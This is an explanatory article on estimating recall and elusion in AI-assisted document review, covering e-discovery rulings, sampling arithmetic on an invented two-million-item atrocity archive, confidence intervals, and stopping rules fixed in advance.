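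ComplexDiscovery notes that only LinkedIn has the data needed to measure elusion, so the subscribers have to find a gap some other way before they can see the number that might reveal one. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) says sampling and validation made LinkedIn's use of the tool defensible, but the ruling, which doesn't bind other courts, left the subscribers without the results. DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck now works, still counts recall and elusion among the important components of a defensible review.

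A week later, a different magistrate judge in the same district approved a much stricter arrangement in *James v. Cerebras*, because the parties had agreed to it. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties must log changes to the AI's instructions, sample the discard set at 95% confidence, and keep elusion to 3% or less. They must also report recall and precision, as Twigger explains on a podcast about discovery rulings. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises lawyers who want these figures to negotiate for them at the start of the case.

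The 3% elusion limit would be a poor one for an atrocity archive to copy on its own, because software that flagged nothing would pass wherever fewer than 3% of items were relevant. Reporting recall, as the parties were also required to do, would expose that failure.

Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025, according to a law firm's account that ComplexDiscovery relays. The tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review, and it accepted the technology as an aid to human reviewers under rigorous checks. But it questioned whether large language models could handle a case that complex.

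### Where 75% and 80% come from

No standards body had set a recall threshold when Grossman and Cormack wrote their chapter, though lawyers often talk as if a review were complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%. One early source is a 1985 experiment by the information scientists Blair and Maron, in which the legal teams considered 75% adequate but fell far short of it. Gilbert's appendix gave the range something closer to official support by describing an estimate of 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of," an adequate review, provided that a subject expert has judged the sample.

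Expecting less than 100% recall is reasonable. Two lawyers will disagree about some documents, so even an excellent review will look imperfect when another lawyer checks it. The last relevant documents also take the most work to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, raising recall from 80% to 92% tripled the reading. But neither reason supports 75% in particular, and that figure seems to have stuck largely because people kept repeating it.

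Ahmadia and colleagues call the fixed threshold a misconception. They argue that the target should depend on the needs of the case, so a high-stakes patent dispute may warrant a different target from a routine employment claim. They also point out that recall doesn't measure wasted effort: a review with 95% recall and 10% precision returns nine irrelevant documents for each relevant one. Recall is also hard to measure. They recommend that the parties agree in advance on what to measure and, where appropriate, when to stop, and that reviewers examine what the software missed as well as the numbers.

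Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells both the tool that LinkedIn used and RelativityOne, the ICC prosecutor's review platform. A software company has an interest in flexible standards because its customers can fail a fixed one. The article also suggests that parties avoid committing to specific numerical results before the review and leave room to renegotiate if reaching the target proves too costly. Both suggestions help the party doing the search. But the case against a single threshold doesn't depend on who makes it, and Gilbert's appendix had already warned that a review below the usual range may be adequate and one above it may not be.

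The article's arguments are stronger against relying on recall alone than against setting any minimum. The difficulty of measuring recall, for instance, is a reason to report the uncertainty and perhaps take a larger sample. If the target should depend on what is at stake, an archive of evidence about killings can't simply adopt the figure that lawyers use in disputes about chicken prices.

### What an atrocity archive lacks

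An archive could copy most of the Broiler Chicken protocol fairly easily. It would need random samples from each group, a qualified reader who doesn't know the earlier decisions, and someone to study the relevant documents that the review missed. But the civil system also relies on conditions that an archive may not have.

First, civil cases have an opponent with a reason to check the review. Companies suing chicken producers over prices have a financial interest in finding what the producers failed to hand over, and lawyers to look for it. They may know which executives dealt with each other and notice that one of them seems to have sent no email in March. An archive such as the IIIM's has no equivalent opponent. The prosecutors it serves can't search the repository themselves and have little reason to suspect that something is missing. A defence lawyer would have a strong reason to look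 for gaps, but usually appears only after investigators have identified a suspect, when much of the screening is over. Victims' families rarely know what the archive holds.

Beeler's rule would therefore work badly here. If the archive waited for someone to demonstrate a specific gap before releasing its error rates, it might never have to release them. It would need to measure its misses and show someone the results voluntarily.

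A judge in a civil case can compare the cost of further review with the amount in dispute. This is only one of the six factors in Rule 26, but it helps the judge weigh the others. The conviction of a man who shot prisoners has no monetary value to use in that comparison. The importance of the issues would favour almost unlimited searching, while the archive's resources would not, and Rule 26 provides no formula for weighing one against the other.

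The burden of reviewing more documents also falls on different people. A company that has to review another 100,000 documents pays more lawyers, while an archive with a fixed budget has to take analysts off another request. Higher recall in one investigation may therefore mean a slower answer, or none, in the next. An archive could still weigh the benefits of further review, but against analysts' hours and unanswered requests instead of dollars.

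Finally, civil reviewers know what they are looking for because the requests are in writing. Under Gilbert's order, a document is responsive if it matches at least one request. The parties may argue about the wording, but a lawyer can then judge each sampled document against the final list. The IIIM, by contrast, keeps receiving new requests, and some will concern crimes or suspects that nobody there has yet heard of. A recall of 90% on current requests is therefore little evidence of recall on future ones. If the list had covered only executions, validation would probably have counted a decision to skip the Facebook photo of Amjad Youssef as correct.

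## How is the share of missed items estimated?

Reviewers estimate the number of missed items by reading a random sample of the discard set and scaling up from what they find. This works well when relevant items are fairly common. When only one item in a thousand is relevant, a sample of ordinary size will probably contain no missed items, whether the review was excellent or missed half the evidence.

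### From elusion to recall

Written as formulas, recall and elusion compare the same misses with different totals:

- Recall = relevant items found ÷ (relevant items found + relevant items missed)
- Elusion = relevant items missed ÷ all items in the discard set

Reading a sample of the discard set gives an estimate of elusion. Multiplying that by the size of the discard set gives the number missed, which can then go into the first formula:

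- Recall = found ÷ (found + elusion × size of the discard set)

Ahmadia and colleagues work through a case with a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. The software flags 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant. Sampling shows an elusion of 5% among the other 900,000, so the software missed 45,000 relevant documents. Recall is therefore only 55%.

People often take an elusion of 1% to mean a recall of 99%. A little algebra shows when that would be true:

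- Share of relevant items missed = elusion × share of the archive discarded ÷ prevalence

Elusion is the share of discarded items that are relevant. Grossman and Cormack write that "by itself, elusion conveys no useful information." It equals the share of relevant items missed only if the share of the archive discarded equals the share that is relevant, for instance if half the archive is relevant and the software discards half. If 2% of an archive is relevant and the software discards 98% of it, an elusion of 1% means that the review missed 49% of the relevant items.

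The same elusion result can therefore come from a good review or a poor one. In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, the e-discovery specialist Lilith Bat-Leah describes two reviews that each leave 100,000 documents unread. In each, a sample of 383 unread documents contains five relevant ones, which suggests that the review missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. The first review found 30,000 relevant documents, so its recall is between 91% and 99%. The second found 4,000, so its recall could be as low as 57%.

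A percentage of this kind seems to have misled the judge in *Biomet*. The defendant reported that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the documents its search terms had excluded were relevant. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, guidelines published in 2023 by a non-profit and an engineers' association, calculates that this amounted to between 85,800 and 207,480 relevant documents. The guidelines therefore recommend that parties compare numbers of documents when they test search terms, and suggest aiming to keep ten relevant documents for every relevant one excluded, a recall of 91%.

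### An invented archive of two million items

Relevant items may be much rarer in atrocity archives than in these civil examples. The following example uses an invented archive to illustrate what sampling can show when relevant items are that rare.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for reading | 1,800 | 38,200 | 40,000 |
| Discard set | 200 | 1,959,800 | 1,960,000 |
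| Whole archive | 2,000 | 1,998,000 | 2,000,000 |

Recall is 90%, prevalence is 0.1%, and elusion is about 0.01%, or one item in 9,800. Assume people read all 40,000 flagged items and judge them correctly, so the investigators know they have found 1,800 relevant items but don't know about the other 200.

They now read 3,000 items drawn at random from the discard set, more than many civil reviews sample. On average, such a sample contains 0.3 relevant items, and there is a 74% chance that it contains none.

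A random sample with no relevant items doesn't show that the whole discard set has none. If a share *p* of the discard set is relevant, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains no relevant ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%. Investigators who read *n* items and find none relevant can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that elusion (*p*) is at most 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

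For a sample of 3,000 items, the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,960 relevant items in a discard set of 1,960,000. The lower bound on recall, the lowest recall compatible with the sample at that confidence, is 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 1,960), or 48%. The investigators therefore can't rule out that they have missed half of the relevant items, even though the software found nine in ten and the test turned up no misses.

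The other likely results are no more helpful:

| Relevant items in a sample of 3,000 | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 100% | 48% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% | 37% |
| 2 | 3% | 58% | 30% |

None of the estimates is close to the true recall of 90%. A sample this small can't produce an estimate that close, because each relevant item in it stands for 653 relevant items in the discard set.

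Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the rule of three as a practical way to confirm that elusion is below some threshold. They note that finding nothing relevant in 300 discarded documents is enough to show that elusion is at most 1%. That is correct and would be useful in many lawsuits, but in the invented archive, an elusion of 1% would mean 19,600 missed items and a recall of 8%.

### The sample that would be large enough

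Investigators can also run the calculation backwards. They choose the recall they want to certify, work out how many misses it allows, and then find the smallest sample that would rule out more than that, provided it contains no relevant items. For the invented archive, with 1,800 items found, the results at 95% confidence are:

| Recall to certify | Most misses allowed | Discards to read, with nothing relevant among them | Hours at one minute each |
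|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | about 29,000 | 480 |
| 95% | 94 | about 61,000 | 1,020 |
| 99% | 18 | about 286,000 | 4,770 |

Certifying 90% would require reading nearly 30,000 discarded items, compared with the 40,000 items covered in the review. Certifying 99% would require reading nearly 300,000, about seven times as many items as the software flagged. If the items were seven-minute videos, the smaller sample would take one person almost two working years to watch.

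Civil reviews can often use far smaller samples. Bat-Leah's second review found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread, so a recall of 75% allowed up to 1,333 misses. By the rule of three, a sample of about 225 unread documents with no relevant ones among them would have been enough to show recall of at least 75%. The invented archive would need a sample of about 9,800 to show the same recall.

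A larger discard set requires a larger sample because the same number of misses is spread more thinly. If the archive gained another two million items, all irrelevant and all correctly discarded, recall would still be 90%, but certifying that figure would require twice the sample, nearly 59,000 items.

No design can entirely avoid the work of reading discarded items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove two results about tests of this kind. First, no number of labels from flagged items alone can set a useful limit on what the software missed. Second, a test that is valid wherever the misses lie requires reading, on average, a number of discards proportional to the size of the discard set divided by *m*, if it is to have a good chance of ruling out *m* misses when there are none. This holds even if the testers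 choose each item based on what they have read so far, and even if they also read every flagged item. A plain random sample already achieves this rate, up to a constant factor.

#### Why a review that meets its target usually fails

The invented review would fail a test for 90% recall about 95% of the time, even though its recall is exactly 90%. A random sample of 29,000 discards would contain three of the 200 missed items on average, and finding one is enough to fail the test.

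The test is designed so that a review with recall below the 90% target has at most a 5% chance of being certified. A review that only just reaches the target is almost indistinguishable from one that just falls short, so it will usually fail too. A review would need a true recall of about 97.5% to pass half the time, and with a recall of 95% it would pass about one time in four. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that recall is below 90%, and an institution that promises to certify 90% recall needs software that achieves considerably more.

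Investigators can allow a few misses if they read a larger sample. If they read about 100,000 discards and accept up to five relevant items among them, the risk of wrongly certifying a review with recall below 90% stays at about 5%. A review with a true recall of 95% would then pass more than 60% of the time. The extra reading mainly makes good reviews less likely to fail by chance.

Drawing a second, independent sample after a failed test nearly doubles the chance that a review just below the target will pass, from about 5% to almost 10%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the investigators finalize both the screening method and the test before they look at any of the test labels. If they retrain the software on the misses they just found, they need a fresh sample to test the new version. A similar problem arises when people repeatedly check whether they can stop reading.

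### Margins of error and exact intervals

Lawyers often report recall as a single number with a margin of error, such as 76% plus or minus 4 points. The Future Society/IEEE guidelines set out how to calculate one. If *F* is the estimated number of relevant items found and *M* the estimated number missed, recall is *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), and its variance is approximately:

- (*F*² × variance of *M* + *M*² × variance of *F*) ÷ (*F* + *M*)⁴

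The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times the square root of the recall estimate's variance. In one of the guidelines' examples, a review marks 150,000 documents as relevant and leaves out 1,850,000. Reviewers sample 400 documents from the first group and find that 320 are relevant, so they estimate that the review found 120,000 relevant documents. They sample 3,400 from the second group and find that 68 are relevant, so they estimate that it missed 37,000. Estimated recall is 120,000 out of 157,000, or 76.4%, plus or minus 4.3 percentage points.

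That example has a prevalence of about 8%. The same formula fails in the invented archive. If the sample of 3,000 discards contains no relevant items, the estimated number missed and its variance are both zero, so the formula gives a recall of 100% with a margin of error of zero. If the sample contains one relevant item, the formula gives 73% plus or minus 38 points, which puts the upper end at 111%. The guidelines advise against symmetric margins when prevalence is below about 0.5% or estimated recall is above about 95%.

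They also show how quickly margins widen as relevant documents become rarer. For each level of prevalence, they recommend a sample size for the discard set and list the margins that could result, counting only outcomes with an estimated recall of at least 60%:

| Prevalence | Discards to sample | Median of the possible margins | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 2,230 | ±4.2 points | ±5.0 points |
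| 3% to 5% | 5,080 | ±5.1 points | ±7.5 points |
| 1% to 2% | 9,570 | ±6.9 points | ±11.8 points |
| Below 1% | 12,050 | ±10.0 points | ±56.1 points |

At a prevalence of 1% to 2%, only 60% of the possible margins would be within 5 points, even with 200,000 sampled discards. The invented archive, with a prevalence of 0.1%, falls well within the last row. If a sample of 12,050 of its discards contained no relevant items, the lower bound on recall would rise to 79%. But seven times in ten, the sample would contain at least one relevant item, and with exactly one, the bound would be 70%.

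The guidelines add that a test with a wide margin of error can still be useful if even the low end of the range would be acceptable. They also warn against demanding narrow margins, because a party can get them by collecting fewer documents. A narrower collection has a higher prevalence of relevant documents, and nobody measures what it left out. An archive could improve its statistics in the same way by running a keyword filter before its screening software.

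#### Exact intervals

An exact binomial interval avoids the formula's problems by working directly with the count. If a reviewer finds one relevant item in 3,000, the upper limit is the elusion rate at which a sample of that size would contain one relevant item or none only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would contain one or more only 2.5% of the time. Any rate between the two is compatible with the result. For the invented archive, that means between about 16 and about 3,640 missed items, and a recall between 33% and 99%. The interval is lopsided, as it should be, and can't go above 100%.

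When a sample contains nothing relevant, the rule of three closely approximates the exact upper limit on elusion. Some apparent disagreements arise because there are two versions of that limit. The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, since the only concern is that elusion is higher than it looks. Grossman and Cormack use a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% on each side. For a sample of 1,600 with nothing relevant, their limit is therefore 0.23%, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. They conclude that sampling can't produce a reasonable estimate of a very small percentage, and that a sample of 1,600 gives only a coarse upper limit on what the software missed.

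The hypergeometric distribution is more accurate than the binomial when the sample is a sizeable part of the discard set, because it accounts for each item being read at most once. The choice makes little difference for a sample of 3,000, but for the 99% target above, using the hypergeometric lowers the required sample from about 309,000 to 286,000.

Exact intervals are usually somewhat wider than they need to be. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) explains that an exact interval covers the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, and often more. Approximate intervals can come closer to 95% on average. That may be fine for a company that runs hundreds of reviews, but an archive reporting on one investigation has more reason to want the guarantee, even if it has to report a lower number.

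### When the estimate of prevalence is itself uncertain

Some reviewers draw one random sample from the whole archive and calculate recall from the relevant items in it. This avoids combining separate estimates, but only the relevant items in the sample count toward the recall estimate. In the study that *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* reanalyses, an expert read 1,000 of 45,004 documents from opioid litigation and judged 73 relevant. One of the reviews being compared had found 47 of the 73, a recall of 64.4%. With so few relevant documents, the 95% interval is wide, from 52.3% to 75.3%.

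Ahmadia and colleagues point out that a sample must contain about 385 *relevant* documents to estimate recall to within 5 points. Lawyers often give that figure as the size of the whole sample. To find 385 relevant documents, reviewers would need to read about 3,850 at a prevalence of 10%, and about 385,000 in the invented archive. The figure assumes the worst case, a recall near 50%. At a recall of 90%, about 140 relevant documents would be enough, but finding them in the invented archive would still mean reading about 140,000.

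A method that requires less reviewing is to estimate prevalence early on, sample only the discard set at the end, and subtract the estimated misses from the estimated total of relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues apply it to a collection of 500,000 documents. An initial sample puts prevalence at about 2%, or 10,000 relevant documents. The review marks 8,500 documents as relevant and discards 491,500. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discards and find ten relevant ones, so elusion is 0.67%, with an interval of roughly 0.35% to 1.2%. This implies about 3,290 missed documents, with an interval of 1,720 to 5,900. Subtracting 3,290 from 10,000 leaves about 6,710 relevant documents found, a recall of 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%.

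The paper presents the width of this interval as an unavoidable consequence of low prevalence. But the stated interval omits a source of error, because the calculation treats the 10,000 as exact although it too comes from a sample. If that first sample had contained 30 relevant documents out of 1,500, the total could plausibly be as low as 6,800. With 3,290 missed, recall would be about 52%.

Fixing the total also determines how many relevant documents the review can have found. If 5,900 are missing from a total of exactly 10,000, the review found only 4,100, so more than half of the 8,500 documents it marked as relevant must be irrelevant. Reviewers can check this directly by sampling the 8,500. Suppose they read 500 and find 395 relevant. The number found is then between about 6,400 and 7,000. Combining the low end of this range with the high end of the range for missed documents, and vice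 versa, gives a recall of 52% to 80%. Reading 500 more documents therefore narrows the interval from 42 points to 28, and the interval no longer depends on the early estimate of prevalence.

Sampling the flagged items as well as the discards makes the recall estimate less certain when relevant items are rare in both groups. In the invented archive, investigators might read only 2,000 of the 40,000 flagged items and find 90 relevant. They could then allow a 2.5% risk of error for the number found and 2.5% for the number missed. With a sample of 3,000 discards that contained nothing relevant, the lower bound on recall would fall from 48% to about 38%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an exact method for combining the two samples. If analysts have read everything the software flagged, the archive needs a sample of flagged items mainly to check the analysts' work.

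### What a test of the discard set alone leaves out

Many civil reviews have skipped that check. An elusion-only test samples the items nobody read and assumes that people's decisions on the rest were correct. In the earlier example of the Broiler Chicken protocol, that assumption raised the recall estimate from 78% to 84%.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example of how far this can mislead. Reviewers have accepted 250,000 documents and rejected 750,000, and another 4,000,000 remain unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 76%. Samples of the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents are relevant, as are 300,000 of the rejected ones, so recall is really 37%. The example assumes that two in five rejections were wrong, which would be a remarkably bad review. Its author,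 Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests.

Tests on real documents have nevertheless shown large gaps. Forrest cites a 2024 study, co-written by Grossman and Cormack, of 169,000 documents from an actual review. In five of its comparisons, elusion-only tests gave recall estimates 16 to 36 points higher than samples of all the groups did. In the worst case, the elusion-only estimate was 91% when recall was really 55%.

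The opioid study had a similar result. The software's own test found nothing relevant in a sample of the discards, which gave an estimated recall of 100%. The expert, who read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the review's decisions, estimated recall at 64%. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* reports that the software alone had selected 97% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and that the first reviewers then rejected about a third of those. How many of those rejections were mistakes depends on how accurate the expert's judgments were.

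Software can make this weakness easy to overlook. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for the test built into the company's active learning tool, describes two options. "Elusion Only" samples unread documents ranked below the cut-off. "Elusion with Recall" samples the whole collection and reports recall, but if a sampled document already has a human decision, the software assumes that decision is correct and doesn't send the document for another review. The manual warns that the test "does not check for human error" and recommends separate quality checks. An institution that quoted the recall figure from the second option without those checks could overstate the share of relevant documents it had found.

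Courts have begun to reject validation that samples only the unread documents. Uber proposed this in its litigation, and the court instead required samples from all three groups. In *Insulin Pricing*, the judge ordered the Broiler Chicken method because the defendant's similar proposal could have led to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

Grossman and Cormack recommend a combined sample of 2,400 documents for most civil cases: 400 accepted documents, 400 that people rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. Those numbers are too small for an archive in which relevant items are very rare. If a sample of 1,600 discards from the invented archive contained nothing relevant, up to 0.23% of all discards could still be relevant by Grossman and Cormack's limit, and the lower bound on recall would be about 29%.

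### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

In a plain random sample, nearly all the items reviewers read are obviously irrelevant. If the software ranks items well, most of those it missed scored just below the cut-off, so it makes sense to sample more heavily there. Statisticians call this stratified sampling when they divide the items into groups and sample each at its own rate, and importance sampling when each item has its own chance of selection. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes an adaptive version, which selects items in batches and uses the labels from earlier batches to choose the next one. It argues that plain sampling makes poor use of labels when one class is extremely rare.

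Investigators could split the invented archive's discard set into the 60,000 items with the highest scores and the 1,900,000 below them, then read 10,000 items from each group, or 20,000 in all. If 190 of the 200 missed items are in the first group and ten are in the second, they would typically find about 32 relevant items in the first group and none in the second.

They have to count each relevant item in the sample as the number of items it represents, because the sample deliberately contains a much larger share of high-scoring items than the discard set does. All 32 relevant items came from the first group, where they read one item in six, so each stands for six and together they stand for 192. In the second group they read one item in 190, so a relevant item there would have stood for 190, but they found none. The estimate is therefore 192 missed items and a recall of 90%, which is very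 close to the true figures. Dividing 32 by 20,000 and applying that rate to the whole discard set would instead give more than 3,100 missed items and a recall of 36%.

A plain random sample of 20,000 discards would typically contain only two missed items. Its recall estimate would also be correct on average, but one sample in eight would contain no missed items and give an estimate of 100%, while others would give 82% or less. The weighted sample would usually give an estimate between 88% and 93%. About one time in twenty, it would include a missed item from the low-scoring group, and the estimate would drop to about 82%.

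However, the weighted sample gives a weaker guarantee. In the typical case above, the investigators have read only 10,000 of the 1,900,000 low-scoring items, and what they found is compatible with about 700 misses in that group. Allowing for the uncertainty in the first group as well, the lower bound on recall is about 65%, compared with about 75% for the plain sample with two relevant items in it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's result explains the difference. A guarantee that holds wherever the misses are requires enough reading in every part of the discard set, but half the reading in the weighted sample is concentrated in 3% of it.

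So the choice depends on how far investigators trust the scores. If misses cluster below the cut-off, weighted sampling gives a much better estimate for the same effort. But the scores come from the software under test, and some errors put relevant items at the bottom of the ranking. A scanned order that OCR has turned into gibberish may score no higher than a blank page. An archive could sample such files separately, along with videos that have no usable transcript, instead of relying on their scores. It would still need to read a random sample of the remaining files to catch failures that nobody has thought of.

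Stratified sampling also suits archives that grow. The Future Society/IEEE guidelines extend their example with a second delivery of 500,000 documents, which reviewers screen and test separately. Because the second set is smaller and has a lower elusion, a sample of 600 of its discards is enough. The reviewers add the numbers found and missed, and the variances, across both sets and get a combined recall of 78.1%, plus or minus 4.0 points. An archive that receives a new hard drive every few weeks could update its estimate this way without starting again, as long as the software and the question stay the same.

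## When can reviewers stop, and what can they then guarantee?

Continuous active learning has no built-in stopping point. The estimates described so far assume that the review has already ended and that nobody used the estimate to decide when to stop. An estimate used that way becomes too optimistic. Reviewers can avoid this by setting a stopping rule in advance, but the resulting guarantee covers only the archive and the question for which they drew their sample.

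### What a dry spell can mean

As reviewers work down the ranking, they find fewer relevant items, until whole batches contain none. They may have found nearly everything, or the software may be unable to recognise the rest. For example, the software may have learned only from typed transfer orders. After people have read those, handwritten prison lists and voice messages about the same detainees may still be near the bottom of the ranking. If someone comes across one of those lists by other means and labels it, reviewers may suddenly start finding many more relevant items.

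When relevant items are rare, runs of irrelevant items are also common by chance. In the invented archive, 2,000 of two million items are relevant. If the ranking became no better than random order after reviewers had found half of them, the next 50 items would all be irrelevant about 97% of the time, and the next 1,000 about 60% of the time.

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) tested the rule of stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row on 21 collections of scientific papers whose relevant papers were already known. The rule saved 41% of the reading on average, but it missed the target of 95% recall in 39% of cases.

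### Heuristic, sample-based and interventional rules

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, divide stopping rules into three groups according to the information they use.

Heuristic rules use only the decisions that reviewers make anyway. The knee method, for example, plots the number of relevant items found against the number read. The curve climbs steeply and then bends, and the rule compares its slope before and after the bend. Once reviewers have read at least 1,000 items and found at least 150 relevant ones, they stop when the slope before the bend is six times the slope after it. If they have found only 20, the ratio has to be 136. The method was designed for a recall of 70%, and its inventors didn't discuss how to adapt it to other targets.

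Yang and his colleagues propose a heuristic that works for any target. They estimate how many relevant items remain by adding up the software's predicted probabilities of relevance for all unread items. This did well in their tests, but it depends on the probabilities being right. If the software gives handwritten lists a probability near zero, they add almost nothing to the estimate, even if they are relevant.

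Sample-based stopping rules use a random sample that people judge separately. In the target method, people draw items at random until they have found ten relevant ones, then hide those ten from the software. The review continues until it has found all ten.

Interventional rules change how the review selects items. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen have reviewers switch partway through from ranked to random order, which lets them test how much relevant material is left. In *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Li and Kanoulas (2020) instead sample throughout the review. Yang and colleagues point out that such methods make active learning less efficient, and that people using commercial software often can't change how it selects items.

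A stopping rule can be invalid even if it uses a random sample. In the countdown method, reviewers estimate the total number of relevant items from an early random sample and stop once they have found the desired share of that total. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate the results for a collection of 20,000 papers, 500 of them relevant, with an early sample of 1,000. With a target of 95%, reviewers stop too soon 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, the estimate is so high that they read the whole collection without reaching the number they are looking for.

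### Checking until the result looks good

A more common rule is to judge a random sample, check after each batch what share of the sample's relevant documents the review has found, and stop when that share reaches the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* proves that this rule is biased, using a simple case in which every document is relevant.

Suppose the sample contains 50 relevant items and the target recall is 80%, so the team stops when the review has found 40 of them. If the sample happens to contain too many items that are easy to find, the fortieth turns up early and the team stops too soon. Average recall at the stopping point is 40 ÷ 51, or 78%, only slightly below the target, but the chance of ending below 80% is about 58%.

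A recall estimate of 80% from 50 relevant items would normally have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That margin doesn't apply here because the final estimate could not have been lower. The team would have kept reading until the estimate reached 80%, whatever the true recall.

Drawing a new sample for each check causes a similar problem. Many teams read until the review seems finished, then sample the unread items. If the sample contains anything relevant, they add the sample to the training data, resume reading and later test a new sample. If recall stayed just below the target, the review would still pass at least one of ten independent tests at 95% confidence about 40% of the time. Recall rises as the team reads more, so the real risk is probably lower, but nobody can say what it is.

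Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how a team that wants several chances to stop can divide the permitted risk among ten cut-offs chosen in advance, testing each at 0.5% instead of 5%. Each test then needs a sample about 77% larger to pass with no relevant items found.

### A rule fixed in advance

David Lewis, Eugene Yang and Ophir Frieder set out a valid alternative in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. They consider the order in which a review would find the relevant items if it ran to the end, and the point in that order at which recall reaches 80%. Reviewers don't know where that point is, but they can use a random sample to tell when they have probably passed it.

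In its simplest form, the rule works as follows:

1. Before the review starts, people draw items at random from the whole archive and judge them until they have a fixed number of relevant ones, *r*. They keep these judgments away from the software and the reviewers.
2. Each of the *r* items is equally likely to be any relevant item in the archive. The chance that it comes before the 80% point is therefore at most 0.8.
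3. The chance that all *r* come before that point is at most 0.8 multiplied by itself *r* times, or 0.8ʳ.
4. Reviewers stop once they have reached all *r* items. They have stopped too early only if all *r* came before the 80% point.
5. For 95% confidence, this chance must be below 0.05. Since 0.8¹³ is 0.055 and 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044, the sample needs 14 relevant items.

The same calculation gives the sample for any other target:

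| Recall to certify at 95% confidence | Relevant items needed in the sample | Items to judge at 1% prevalence | Items to judge at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

The last two columns are averages, because finding rare items in a random sample depends on chance. The rule also slightly overstates what a small archive needs. If only 2,000 items are relevant, about a tenth fewer than 299 would be enough for 99%, but reviewers don't know in advance how many items are relevant.

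Reviewers can check their progress after every item without weakening this guarantee, because they decided before starting how many sample items they must reach. The guarantee also holds for any reading order, as long as nothing in the sample influences what they read next. They can follow the software's ranking, run keyword searches or pursue a witness's tip. This suits criminal investigators, who rarely work down a single list.

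The stopping rule takes almost the same number of judgments as testing the discard set, which also took about 29,000 to certify 90% recall in the invented archive. But a review with a recall of exactly 90% would usually fail that test. With the stopping rule, reviewers instead continue until they can certify the target, which could make the review long.

If someone wrongly marks one irrelevant sample item as relevant, and the software correctly ranks it near the bottom, reviewers may have to read almost the whole archive to reach it. Under the guarantee, a relevant item also counts as found once a reviewer has read it, even if that reviewer fails to recognise it as relevant.

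#### Why a larger sample can save work

Reviewers can leave some sample items unfound if they start with more. The general rule requires them to reach *j* of the *r* relevant items, where *j* is the smallest number for which the chance that *j* or more come before the 80% point is at most 5%. Every row of this table certifies a recall of 80% at 95% confidence:

| Relevant items in the sample | Items reviewers must reach before stopping | Average recall when they stop |
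|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Accepting lower recall saves money because the last relevant items take the most reading to find. With 14 sample items, reviewers have to keep reading until they find all of them, and about one time in eight this takes them past 99% recall.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* reports a test on about 161,000 Reuters news documents, sorted into topics. For each of nine topics and each sample size, the researchers drew 100 random samples and counted all the reading, including the samples themselves. For one topic, the worst case required 14 times as much reading with 14 relevant sample items as with 30. For another, the worst sample of 14 kept reviewers reading through 759 of the 805 batches. For most topics, 21 relevant items required more reading than 14, while 22 required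 less, because 22 is the smallest sample that lets reviewers stop with one of its items still unfound.

The exception was Algeria, the topic of only 0.24% of the documents. The software ranked the relevant documents so high that reviewers found all of them within the first 6,400, while random sampling meant reading about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one. The smallest sample therefore required the least reviewing overall.

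An atrocity archive may resemble this exception. At a prevalence of 0.1%, increasing the number of relevant items in the sample from 14 to 30 means judging another 16,000 items on average. The extra judging is worthwhile if the software ranks so poorly that finding the last sample item would take even more reading. Overshooting the target is also less wasteful for a prosecutor than for a company that only has to meet a legal obligation, because the extra relevant items may be useful evidence.

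### Stopping rules in medical research

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they screen thousands of papers for a systematic review, which combines all the studies on a question. Under Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule, they follow the software's ranking until a heuristic suggests that they are nearly finished, then read the remaining papers in random order. After each one, they calculate how likely they would be to find so few relevant papers if recall were still below target. They stop when that probability falls below 5%.

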